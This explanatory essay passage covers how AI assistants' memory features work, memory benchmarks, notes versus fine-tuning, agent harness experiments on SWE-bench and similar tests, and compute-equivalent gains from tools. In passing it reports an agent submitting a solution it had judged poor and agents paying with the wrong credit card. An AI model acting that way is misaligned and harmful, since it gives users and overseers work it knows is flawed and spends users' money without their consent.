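Memory is retrieval over notes that the system has written about its user. The model picks out something worth keeping from a conversation, such as "Anna is vegetarian", and the harness stores it. In later conversations, the harness puts the notes back into the context window. It can include them all if there are only a few, but needs a summary or a search if there are many.

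The tool-call cycle is enough to build this. Anthropic offers developers a memory tool that can store notes in ordinary files or a database.

It is harder to decide what to save and when to revise it. ChatGPT has used three approaches. OpenAI's *Dreaming* reports that the first version, in April 2024, saved notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a direct request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. It missed most of what people mentioned in passing and did not update old notes. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the assistant began using all of a user's past conversations in addition to saved notes on 10 April 2025. A background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" reads the chat history and decides what to keep.

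The third version, which began rolling out on 4 June 2026, relies on that background process and can revise a note as time passes. For example, it can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". OpenAI also cut the computation needed to serve free users to about a fifth, and says this made it possible to offer them the feature. Memory needs no new model, but running it for hundreds of millions of people can still be expensive.

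Claude used to condense a user's conversations into one summary, which it refreshed every 24 hours. On 10 July 2026, Anthropic replaced the summary with separate entries that Claude reads and edits during a conversation (Anthropic, *Release notes*, 2026). If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude can use the new date in the very next conversation. On paid plans, Claude can also use retrieval to search old chats. These searches appear as tool calls, with links to the original conversations (Anthropic, *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*).

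Within about five weeks, one company moved towards rewriting notes in the background and another moved towards writing them immediately. Background rewriting can combine hints from many conversations, while immediate notes are never a day behind. Nobody seems to have settled on the best design, even though all the engineering involved is familiar.

Deleting a conversation does not necessarily delete what the assistant saved from it. Claude keeps memory entries from a deleted conversation until the user removes them separately. OpenAI advises users who want to remove a fact to delete both the saved memory and the original chat, and to check the memory summary, stored files and connected apps for other copies. If any copy remains, a later search can retrieve the fact.

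### What the main assistants remember and connect to

An assistant's notes cover only what the user has told it, so it gets other information through connections to the user's mail, files and calendars. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now have both notes and connections, and most of these features launched within a period of about fifteen months.

| Assistant | Memory | Mail, calendar, files and other data |
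|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Saved notes, April 2024; all past chats, April 2025; automatic revision, June 2026 | Gmail, Google Calendar and Contacts, August 2025; sending email from a chat, June 2026; Box, Dropbox and SharePoint in its file library, September 2026; iCloud Mail and Calendar, October 2026 |
| Claude | Paid Max and Pro plans, October 2025; free users, March 2026; separate entries, July 2026 | Microsoft 365, with the power to send email and change calendars and files, July 2026 |
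| Gemini | Import of memories from other assistants, March 2026 | Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, January 2026; OpenTable, Canva and Instacart, from May 2026 |

Most of the dates come from the companies' release notes. iThinkDifferent's *ChatGPT now connects to Gmail, Calendar and Contacts* (2025) dates the first ChatGPT entry in the last column to 12 August, when only subscribers to the most expensive plan had access. Woodward's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (2026) announced Gemini's connection to Google's apps on 14 January, as a test version in the United States. By March it was free to all American users, according to Google's *Find out what’s new in the Gemini app in March's Gemini Drop* (2026).

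The connections could usually read before they could act. ChatGPT could look through Gmail about ten months before it could send an email from the same chat, and Claude's Microsoft 365 connection could search before it could write. More recently, the assistants have started looking things up before the user asks. Since August 2026, a new Gmail message has been able to trigger a ChatGPT task, such as summarising an announcement that registration has opened. Google's *Release Notes* (2026) describe a Daily Brief, launched in May, that lists the day's priorities from Gmail, the calendar and earlier chats.

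Memory now also works in longer jobs, not just chat. Since August, Claude has used the same notes in conversation and in Cowork, its agent for office tasks, when Cowork runs on Anthropic's computers. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* presents the benefit as having to repeat yourself less. That saves perhaps a minute each time, but it applies to every task, and having to explain everything again is one reason people do small jobs themselves.

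### Stale and wrong notes

A wrong note in a model's memory can affect every conversation that uses it, whereas a wrong answer in an ordinary chat usually affects only that chat. OpenAI gives the example of a user who has returned to California from Singapore and asks which takeaway places are still open tonight. Because its note about the user is outdated, ChatGPT replies that it is 5:19 on Sunday morning in Singapore and recommends places there that deliver around the clock.

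A model can also draw wrong conclusions about its user from accurate records. Venkatachary lists several such failures that Google has seen or expects in Gemini. A receipt for heavy metal tickets leads the model to recommend similar concerts, although the user bought the tickets as a present for a brother. A bookshop's confirmation email leads it to recommend the sequel to a book that the user returned the next day. It may suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner, because no email mentioned the separation. In these cases the search found a genuine document, and a better embedding model would not help because the user never wrote down the missing fact.

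Correct notes about a user can also make answers worse. Someone who likes coffee shops may ask for help planning a trip to Australia and get a tour of coffee shops, a fault that Google calls "tunnel vision". A model may also fail to keep following a correction. A user who says they don't usually eat steak may still get a steakhouse recommendation a week later. Venkatachary does not report how often these errors happen.

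Users can reduce the damage by editing the notes. ChatGPT shows a summary that the user can correct, and Claude lists its entries by topic. Both can also keep a separate memory for a project, so that details from a novel the user is writing don't appear in advice about a holiday. But checking notes takes some of the effort that memory is meant to save, so many people will probably notice a bad note only after it has spoiled an answer.

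### How well memory works in tests

OpenAI tests how well ChatGPT's memory helps it recall facts about the user, follow the user's preferences, and account for the passage of time in its answers. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the scores.

| Test | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
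| Staying correct over time | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The gains are large for one year, and the failure rate on time-sensitive questions almost halved. But the newer system still ignored or went against a preference more than a quarter of the time, which is a high rate for someone like a vegetarian asking for meal plans. OpenAI designed these questions so that memory would matter, so the improvement in an average conversation must be smaller. If the underlying language model also changed between the two years, part of the gain came from better training rather than from better notes about the user.

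*Chronos* (2026) names LoCoMo and LongMemEval as the two main public benchmarks for memory, and *Field-Theoretic Memory for AI Agents* (2026) describes their designs. LoCoMo has 10 conversations that average 300 turns and span up to 35 sessions, with about 200 questions on each. Some questions need one fact, some need several facts combined, and the rest are about things nobody mentioned, to test whether the model makes up an answer. LongMemEval has 500 questions, each set in a history of more than 50 sessions and 500 turns. They cover facts from one session, reasoning across sessions, dates, preferences, and facts that the user later corrected.

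The correction questions matter most for a real assistant, because people move house and change their minds, but LoCoMo has none. *Chronos* also reports that LoCoMo contains technical errors and that most of its sessions fit inside a modern context window. A model may therefore do well on LoCoMo by rereading the conversation, which makes its score a poor measure of how good its notes are.

Both benchmarks mostly test recall of what somebody said. A person who works with a colleague for a year also learns how to do things, and test designers have begun to test for that. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) tests procedural memory alongside personal memory. *DyadMem* (2026), a test of how agents work with their users, cites a second version of LongMemEval whose subtitle uses "experienced colleagues" as the standard.

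### The difference between a note and a change in the weights

A memory system and a further round of training can both make a model write something different, but they act on different parts of the calculation. At each step the model computes

$$P(\text{next token}\mid c,\theta)$$

which is the probability of each possible next token, given the text in the context window, *c*, and the weights, *θ*. A note changes *c*. Fine-tuning changes *θ*. The developer takes examples of the desired text, measures how badly the model predicts them, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces this error, *L*:

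$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

Here *η* is a small number that sets the step size, and the symbol after it stands for the direction in which the error rises fastest. Training repeats the step many times.

The model can use the note "Anna is vegetarian" from the next conversation onwards, and Anna can read or delete it. But the note takes up tokens whenever the harness includes it, and it has no effect when the search misses it. Training the same fact into the weights would remove the need for a search and take up no space in the context window. But someone would have to pay for a training run, and Anna could not find and delete the fact in the weights. Training on new material can also damage abilities the model already had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The essay *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* argues that newer training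 methods have nearly eliminated this problem.

Millions of personal models would also be harder to run than one shared model. In the discussion below the essay, one commenter argues that OpenAI almost certainly does not fine-tune ChatGPT for each user, because each person's requests would then have to go to the machine holding that person's weights instead of to any idle one. This is slightly overstated, because personal fine-tuning can be stored as a small set of extra weights and copied between machines, though copying and loading them would still take time. Another commenter writes that people who had probed ChatGPT's memory found signs of ordinary retrieval and a written description of the user, but no signs of fine-tuning.

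Another advantage of notes is that they remain usable after a switch to a different model. A user moving to Gemini can paste a prompt from Google into another company's assistant and copy the resulting summary into Gemini. Users have no equivalent way to transfer a change to ChatGPT's weights. A company can also keep everyone's notes when it replaces its model, as OpenAI did several times in 2026.

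A saved note may still change a model's behaviour in ways nobody intended. The essay contrasts a harmless lesson about which folder to file reports in with a stored belief that AI agents are a kind of person. A model told to be helpful and honest to people might apply that instruction quite differently after saving the second note. The essay offers only anecdotes as evidence, but points out that researchers could test the idea with existing memory systems.

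### Whether notes can replace learning on the job

Patel is sceptical about early automation because, he argues, a person improves with practice while a model only receives instructions. The essay on memory makes a similar case by imagining an office worker who cannot form new memories. The worker could follow a manual, but no manual covers all the common mistakes and odd cases that people gradually learn to watch for, even in data entry. According to the essay, developers who try to cover every case with longer instructions find it as maddening as supervising that worker would be.

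The software blogger ezyang, in *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, applies the point to programming. A senior engineer decides whether a project needs crash reports or automated tests without being asked. That judgement depends on who will use the program and what the company wants. Someone could write this down for the model, but would have to do so for every project. The model could gather the information itself, but it might need to interview people. It could also learn continuously, as a new employee does. ezyang expects progress on long tasks to break from its trend once a job needs more context than the harness can supply.

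The way retrieval works gives this argument some support. A search returns notes that resemble the present request. An experienced engineer thinks of last year's outage while working on something that looks unrelated, but a search could miss that connection because the cosine score between the two might be close to zero. Putting every note in the context window avoids that problem, but the novel experiments show that most models use a text less effectively as it gets longer.

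However, much of what people learn at work can be written down. The essay's own example of useful guidance, a warning that two fields on a form are easy to swap, would make a good note. Such notes are also short. At 200 tokens a day, a year of them comes to 73,000 tokens, so a million-token window would hold more than 13 years' worth. Reading one year's notes would cost about 73 cents each time at GPT-6 Astra's standard price, so a developer would still want to condense them. ConvoMem, a 2025 memory benchmark that *DyadMem* cites, has the subtitle "Why your first 150 conversations don't need RAG".

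Experiments show that putting text in a model's context window can replace training when the model needs facts. Without the novels, no model that Du and colleagues tested scored above 11.7%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79.6% when given the whole book, with no change to its weights. The researchers had chosen questions that models could not answer from training, which guaranteed low scores without the book but not a high score with it. OpenAI's 16-point gain on preferences bears more directly on the dispute, because following someone's tastes is part of what an employee learns. The remaining failures, and Google's account of corrections that don't last, suggest that saving a lesson is easier than getting a model to apply it every time.

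Continuous learning would not remove every delay. ezyang notes that nobody can gain the experience of launching a feature until they have launched one. Even a model that updated its weights every night would have to wait as long for the launch as a person would.

Someone could settle the question by giving two copies of a model the same month of work, letting one keep notes, training the other on what happened, and comparing them in the second month. Patel, ezyang and the essay on memory all argue without such a comparison. The result matters less for everyday assistance, because an assistant mostly needs to recall facts such as a diet, an address or the date on a guarantee, and notes can already hold those. But Patel's transcript editor had learned his taste over many drafts, and it is unclear how much of it either of them could have written down.

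## The program around the model: running many steps and checking the results

An agent repeats the tool-call cycle many times, combining tools, documents and notes in one job. Most controlled experiments on harnesses use programming tasks because hidden tests can grade a program automatically, but the same loop can also run an assistant that handles paperwork.

### One job from start to finish

Suppose Anna asks an agent to total last year's household spending by category, using twelve monthly bank statements in her files. The harness first puts her request, the tool descriptions and any relevant notes, such as "count vet bills as household spending", into the context window. It may also ask the model for a short plan and repeat that plan in the context window at every step. For *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a small programming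 harness that works this way.

The model then outputs a request to open January's statement. Fan and colleagues' harness either runs each requested action, holds it for the user's approval, or refuses it. A failed action does not end the job, so a misspelt file name wastes only one step.

By June, the context window is filling up with statements that the model has finished reading, so the harness has to trim the history. When the history takes up 60% of the usable window, Fan and colleagues' harness replaces bulky old results with short markers and stores the originals outside the window. If the history still takes up 85%, the model replaces the oldest steps with a summary. The original request and the latest steps stay word for word. The model can retrieve a stored original, but the stronger models hardly ever did, and having the option did not improve accuracy.

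The harness can also check the model's work. On each statement, the opening balance plus the month's payments in and out should equal the closing balance. If the model has missed a payment, a few lines of ordinary code will find the mismatch, and the harness can have the model read that statement again. Similarly, Fan and colleagues' harness checks for syntax errors and undefined names whenever the model edits a Python file. Such checks catch only certain kinds of error, and the balance would still be correct if the model had filed the vet's bill under travel.

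The loop normally ends with the model's answer, but the harness also needs a limit, because a model can repeat the same mistake indefinitely. Fan and colleagues allowed 300 steps. Their harness sent a reminder after five identical calls in a row and ended the run after eight identical failures. But a limit can stop an agent that has already succeeded. In *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026), 81 runs hit a 20-minute limit, and 22 of them had already produced a correct solution.

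### How errors add up over 20 steps

Suppose a job has 20 steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the job. The chance of finishing correctly is

$$0.95^{20}\approx 0.36$$

Now add a check after each step that catches 80% of errors and allows one retry. A step can succeed at the first attempt, or it can fail, be caught and succeed on the retry:

$$0.95+(0.05\times 0.80\times 0.95)=0.988$$

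$$0.988^{20}\approx 0.79$$

The same model now finishes the job more than twice as often. This calculation assumes that a failure at one step does not affect the others, that a retry is as likely to work as a first attempt, and that the check never rejects correct work. The result is sensitive to the last two assumptions.

| Set-up | Each step ends correct | All 20 steps correct |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 95% | 36% |
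| Check catches 80% of errors, one retry | 98.8% | 79% |
| Same check, but it also rejects 10% of correct results | 98.3% | 71% |
| Same check, but a retry works only 30% of the time | 96.2% | 46% |

The last row is realistic for many jobs, because a retry often fails for the same reason as the first attempt. A model that misreads a blurred figure in a scanned statement will probably misread it again. A retry helps more when the check gives the model new information, such as the size of the mismatch.

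Other features of real work make the simple figure too pessimistic. Errors tend to cluster in hard jobs. If steps never fail in half of all jobs and fail 10% of the time in the other half, the average step succeeds 95% of the time, but 56% of jobs finish without an error. Agents can also recover from many errors. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to look for patterns in 1,634 records of agents at work. On two of the three benchmarks examined, almost every run had at least one failed tool call, even when the agent solved the task.

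Kapoor and colleagues also found that agents that checked their results, for instance by writing tests or comparing sources, were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed. Those that corrected a mistake partway through were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. These correlations probably overstate the effect of checking, because an agent can only check an answer if it has got far enough to have one.

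*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence. The researchers used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and ran every combination of model and harness twice. Their middle harness already compressed the context and retried failed tool calls. Adding self-checks, detection of repeated actions and a way to return to an earlier state raised the success rate of GLM-5.1 from 56.5% to 65.5% and that of GPT-5.4 from 58.5% to 63.5%. Kimi K2.6 gained only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance.

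Checks are harder to write when no test suite exists. Kapoor and colleagues found agents paying for simulated flights with the wrong credit card. Before allowing a payment, a harness could compare the card with the one the user chose, but a developer has to think of that check in advance.

### Experiments that found large differences

In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) tested how much trimming and stall detection help when the context window is small. The plain version of the harness kept the whole conversation and stopped when the window was full. The other version shortened old tool results in stages, keeping the beginning and end of each. When the model repeated a failing command or kept rereading the same material, this version prompted it to try something else. It also guarded against a few predictable command problems.

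Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, completely solved 72 of 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with the modified harness and a 20,480-token window, up from 43 with the plain harness. The same settings also helped three other models, including Devstral, which went from 22 to 53. With a 262,144-token window, the advantage disappeared, as the plain harness solved 102 tasks and the modified one 101. Most of the benefit in the small window therefore seems to come from letting the agent keep working. The modified harness ran the model about twice as many times, 6,517 against 3,280, because the plain one so often ran out of room. Lewis tested the changes as a package, so the experiment doesn't show how much trimming and stall detection each contributed.

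The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the project behind Kapoor and colleagues' paper, shows even larger gaps in its *SWE-bench Verified Mini* table, which covers a 50-task sample of SWE-bench Verified. It compares SWE-Agent, a harness designed for fixing software, with a general-purpose harness that the project also used for other kinds of tasks.

| Model | SWE-Agent | General harness | Cost of all 50 tasks |
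|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% | $506 against $128 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 46% | 12% | $163 against $58 |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 54% | 6% | $259 against $87 |

Most of these scores come from a single run. With 50 tasks, chance can move a score by about 14 points in either direction, but the gaps here are much larger. SWE-Agent also spent roughly three to four times as much, so some of its lead may come from doing more work.

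The leaderboard's team reported another large gap between harnesses in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. CORE-Bench asks an agent to reproduce results from scientific papers, given their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the team's own harness, CORE-Agent, and 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Sonnet 4.5 rose from 44% to 62%. But the older Opus 4.1 did almost 10 points better in CORE-Agent, so the better harness depended on the model.

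Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, found smaller differences on SWE-bench Verified. Changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Epoch AI concluded that harnesses matter most for weaker models.

### Experiments that found small differences

In February 2026, METR tested whether its own simple harnesses were limiting models' performance. It measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a basic agent loop. It ran GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and in Triframe. In Triframe, copies of the model suggest several actions, other copies rate them, and the harness runs the highest-rated one.

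Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised Claude Code and Codex for their own models and given them much longer instructions, but neither product did clearly better than the program METR compared it with. When METR resampled its results many times to see how much chance could matter, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

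Judging by METR's transcripts, one reason may be that people usually use these products interactively, while METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, though there was no user to respond. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code reached the last step of a four-step plan, found that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. A person watching would have told it to try again. METR also notes that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for programming, might have used Codex better.

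In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) reran the same model in the same harness as a control, which most earlier studies had not done. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line and never trims the history. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median 13% of tasks, and rerunning the same harness also altered 13%. Averaged over the seven models, the three harnesses' scores were within 1.5 points of one another.

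They found a similar result for office-style work. On 400 spreadsheet-editing tasks, run with one model, they ruled out a difference of more than 2 points between any two harnesses.

Two other comparisons also found no general winner. Arjmandi used 80 tasks from a private collection, so that models could not have memorised the answers. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in a neutral one that works with any company's models. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in the neutral one. With Opus, Anthropic's harness was 9 points behind on work in existing software projects and almost 24 points ahead on 19 programming-contest puzzles, though Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data. *BC-Bench* (2026) compared Claude Code with GitHub Copilot on 101 bug-fixing tasks, with five runs each, and found no significant difference in either of two comparisons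 that used the same model in both tools.

### Similar scores, different costs

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, for 300 attempts in all. For a given model, the pass rates of any two harnesses differed by at most 8 points, but their reported token use differed widely. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose used 28,142 tokens for each task solved, while OpenCode used 1,147,740, about 40 times as many. The gap was about the same with the second model.

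The real gap in token use is probably much smaller. Both harnesses ran the model about 20 times per task, so Goose's figure works out to only about 750 tokens per run, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. Even mini-SWE-agent, the leanest harness that Liu and Han measured, sent about 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every run, plus the history. Goose's count therefore probably omits much of the text it resends. Vats and Golev argue that the ratio is sound because Goose reports a total, but they also list differences in token accounting as a possible cause of the gap.

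Arjmandi ran into a similar problem. Some harnesses include stored text in their count of input tokens and others do not. An early version of the study did not account for this, so its records overstated the neutral harness's costs by roughly five to eight times.

Liu and Han avoided most of this problem by applying one price list per model to separate counts of stored and new text. The most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash, where the extra spending brought no detectable improvement. These costs matter for everyday products because a company may have to pay them with every user request.

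### Why the results disagree

Many of the large gains come from comparisons with a poor harness. OpenAI's o3 solved 23 of the leaderboard's 50 software tasks in one harness and none in the other, although the failed attempts cost $586. A fault in the set-up probably caused the zero score. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Zhang and colleagues got their largest gains, between 8.5 and 13 points, by starting from a harness with no trimming, retries or checks.

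Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly twice as high on CORE-Bench with Claude Code as with CORE-Agent, but Claude Code gave it no advantage over the basic loop in METR's test. The tasks differed, but the most likely explanation is that CORE-Agent suited the model badly. The leaderboard's team suggests that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, written for weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one, and that newer Claude models are better tuned to Claude Code. Tuning may be part of the explanation, but on its own it should also have given Claude Code an advantage in METR's test.

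If this is right, a developer gains a great deal by replacing a faulty or unsuitable harness but usually gains little by replacing one good harness with another. Liu and Han cite a study of one harness whose token use nearly doubled over 35 successive releases without a significant improvement in its score.

Small context windows explain another part of the disagreement. Fan and colleagues tested four models with and without trimming. On SWE-bench Verified, trimming raised success by an average of 35.7 points with a 32,000-token window but only 2.7 points with a 128,000-token window. Without trimming, 78.7% of runs overflowed the small window and 8.7% the large one. Leading models now have much larger windows, so short jobs should rarely need trimming to succeed, though a long enough job will fill any window.

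Trimming the context can also do harm. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents write whole programs, adding components one at a time to a basic harness, and found that context compression sometimes lowered scores. Compression began only after 350,000 tokens, so the agents had little need for extra room and may have lost details they could have used. File tools and helper agents designed for the task gave the most reliable gains.

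A harness can also suit one model and not another. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses, probably in part because it did not let the model continue when a long reply hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. A developer can adjust a harness to suit each model, but Epoch AI warns that this risks tuning it to the benchmark. The score then improves more than the results users get on other work.

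Faulty grading and differences in hardware also distort scores. After the leaderboard's team corrected mistakes in CORE-Bench's grading and removed an impossible task, Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code rose from 78% to 95%. Comparing 42% with 78% is fairer than comparing it with 95%, because the 42% and 78% scores both came from the original grading. METR found that its scoring had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and it rescored them. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the same model and harness scored 6 points apart with the smallest and largest allowances of computing resources. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leads of less than 3 points unless the test conditions match.

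How much a harness helps also depends on the strength of the model. Fan and colleagues found that showing the model its plan at every step raised the smallest model's success on SWE-bench Verified from 13.6% to 25.2%. For the two strongest models, it slightly lowered success but cut costs by about 30%. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% on the full benchmark in mini-SWE-agent, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, which left almost no room for a more elaborate harness to improve the score. On more open-ended work, such as writing a program from scratch, Hu and colleagues found that a complex harness instead helped stronger models more, because weaker ones could not reliably use its extra features.

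## How much training compute an added tool is worth

Most experiments on tools and harnesses report gains in percentage points, but ten points may be much harder to gain on one test than on another. A slightly larger model may be enough to gain ten points on school arithmetic, while the same gain on research mathematics may require several generations of models. Some language tests measure how well a model predicts the next word instead of giving a percentage score. Readers therefore can't tell from scores alone whether a calculator helps a model more than a search engine does.

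*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common scale for such gains. The compute-equivalent gain is how much extra training compute would have raised the score by the same amount. Calculating it takes four steps.

1. Measure the score *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score *p\** of a model trained with the same compute *C*, with the enhancement.
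3. Estimate *C′*, the training compute a model would need to reach *p\** without the enhancement.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain}=\frac{C'}{C}$$

If a model with a search engine scores as well as a model without one that was trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5.

The third step is difficult because nobody trains a very large model just to measure *C′*. Davidson and colleagues worked only from other researchers' published results. Where a small model with the enhancement beat a larger one without it, the ratio of their training compute gave a lower bound on how much the enhancement was worth. Otherwise, they fitted a line to the scores of unenhanced models of different sizes and extended it.

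### Toolformer and LATS

Toolformer, the model fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools, has 6.7 billion weights. It beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that Toolformer took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train and GPT-3 about 3.1 × 10²³:

$$\frac{3.1\times10^{23}}{1.5\times10^{22}}\approx 21$$

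The smaller model outperformed the larger one, so the reported gain is equivalent to more than 20 times the training compute. On question answering, it outperformed OPT, a model with 66 billion weights, for a gain of more than 7 times. On translation it showed no significant improvement, although one of its tools was a translation system. The value of the same five tools therefore ranged from no significant gain to more than 20 times the training compute, depending on the task. Toolformer and GPT-3 belong to different model families, so other differences between them may account for part of the result.

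The second example needs extrapolation. Language Agent Tree Search, or LATS, is a harness in which a model tries several actions, estimates how promising each one is, and explores the better ones further. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, LATS scored 71 and the simpler ReAct loop scored 32, a difference of 39 points. To convert this into compute, Davidson and colleagues used another study, in which GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 with ordinary prompting. They estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much compute to train. If every tenfold increase adds 15 points, a gain of 39 points takes 39/15 = 2.6 tenfold increases:

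$$10^{39/15}\approx 400$$

Only two scores determine the slope, and the exponent magnifies any error in it. If GPT-4 had been 12 points ahead instead of 15, the estimate would have been about 1,800, and with an 18-point lead it would have been about 150. Davidson and colleagues call the figure very uncertain and leave it out of their summary table.

Even a precise figure would be hard to interpret. ReAct is itself a harness, so the figure of 400 compares two harnesses rather than a harness with a bare model. METR also points out that LATS assumes an agent can submit several answers and get feedback on each. Someone asking an assistant a factual question usually can't give that feedback, because they don't know the answer.

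The result for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, is more reliable because it requires no extrapolation. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with basic prompting, which puts the gain above 10.

### Integrations and training methods in one list

Davidson and colleagues reviewed post-training enhancements, which include almost anything a developer does to a model after its main training. On at least one test, most of these enhancements improved results as much as using more than 5 times the training compute would, and many as much as using more than 20 times. Only some of them connect an existing model to tools, stored text or a harness.

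| Integration | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: five tools | Above 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT: a web browser | Above 13 on one question-answering test | About 0.01% | 1 |
| RETRO: search over stored text | Above 43 on one dataset, lower on others | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1 |
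| LATS: a harness that explores several actions | Above 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 |
| Verification: a second model picks the best of 100 answers | Above 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 |

Two of these rows are weaker evidence for integration than they look. The WebGPT figure shows that giving the model eight times as many human demonstrations of browsing helped more than increasing its size from 13 billion to 175 billion weights. It does not compare models with and without a browser. Its running cost of 1 also looks too low, because a model that browses has to read the pages it opens. RETRO added new weights to the model and trained them, which ordinary retrieval does not require.

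The review also covers two prompting methods, which cost nothing to set up and don't connect the model to anything else. Putting worked examples in the prompt produced a gain above 26 on one group of language tests, and step-by-step prompting produced a gain above 9 on several tests. Both make each answer more expensive because the model has to process or write more text.

The remaining entries are mostly training methods, including the one with the largest gain in the review.

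| Training method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT: training from human feedback | Above 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language tests | About 0.31% |
| Minerva: further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | Above 67 on mathematics, about 5 on other science tests | About 10% |
| Orca: imitating a larger model's explanations | About 10 | About 2.5% |
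| Training on programming puzzles the model wrote and solved | Above 22 on a programming test | About 0.04% |

InstructGPT's figure of 3,900 is based on how often people preferred its answers, which is what its developers trained it to improve. This table in the review is not good evidence for integration.

### Why the multiples are unreliable

A gain of 20 on arithmetic is worth much less than 20 times the training compute, because more training improves a model at nearly everything. The estimates also come disproportionately from favourable cases. Researchers tend to publish the tests on which their method does well, and when a test had several comparisons, Davidson and colleagues generally kept the one with the highest gain.

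An inefficiently trained comparison model also inflates the result. The gain of 9 for step-by-step prompting came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little text for its size. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with Anthropic models that probably didn't have this fault, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, a set of algebra problems, the formula gave 0.05, equivalent to losing 95% of the training compute, even though writing out the steps raised the largest model's accuracy by more than 10 points. The formula failed because the largest model scored below a smaller one without the steps, so the fitted line sloped downwards.

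When extra compute barely improves the score, the formula produces very large estimates. For Minerva, choosing answers by a vote among many attempts was worth an estimated 1,200,000 times as much training compute on a test of competition mathematics, but 6 times as much on an easier mathematics test. Davidson and colleagues consider some of the Minerva estimates implausibly high and suspect that scores don't rise by the same amount each time compute is multiplied by the same factor.

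For many everyday integrations, *C′* does not exist. No amount of training would let a model without tools send Ben a calendar invitation, or tell Anna when her boiler guarantee runs out if the date appears only in her files. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and give no estimate for several agents that could do things a model without tools cannot. The metric therefore works best when a tool improves something the model could already partly do.

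There may be no *C′* even for tasks that involve only reasoning. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes attempts to train models to match a harness's results without it. Models the same size as the harness's model always fell short, though larger models and longer written reasoning narrowed or closed the gap. The paper also proves, given an assumption from complexity theory, that some harnesses can carry out searches that are impossible for a class of models that reason only briefly.

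The metric also leaves out running costs. A developer with ten times the compute would normally spend it on both a larger model and more text. The model would be about √10, or 3.2, times as large and cost about that many times as much to run. LATS achieves a similar gain on HumanEval but multiplies the running cost by 80. If an answer from the original model costs 1 cent, it costs 80 cents with LATS and 3.2 cents from the larger model. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the compute for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, so a model trained with a tenth as much would cost about $5 million. The savings from running the larger model instead of LATS would cover the extra $45 million after about 59 million answers. A popular assistant would reach that number quickly, but a company with a few thousand hard problems would spend far less with LATS.

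### METR's 2024 experiment

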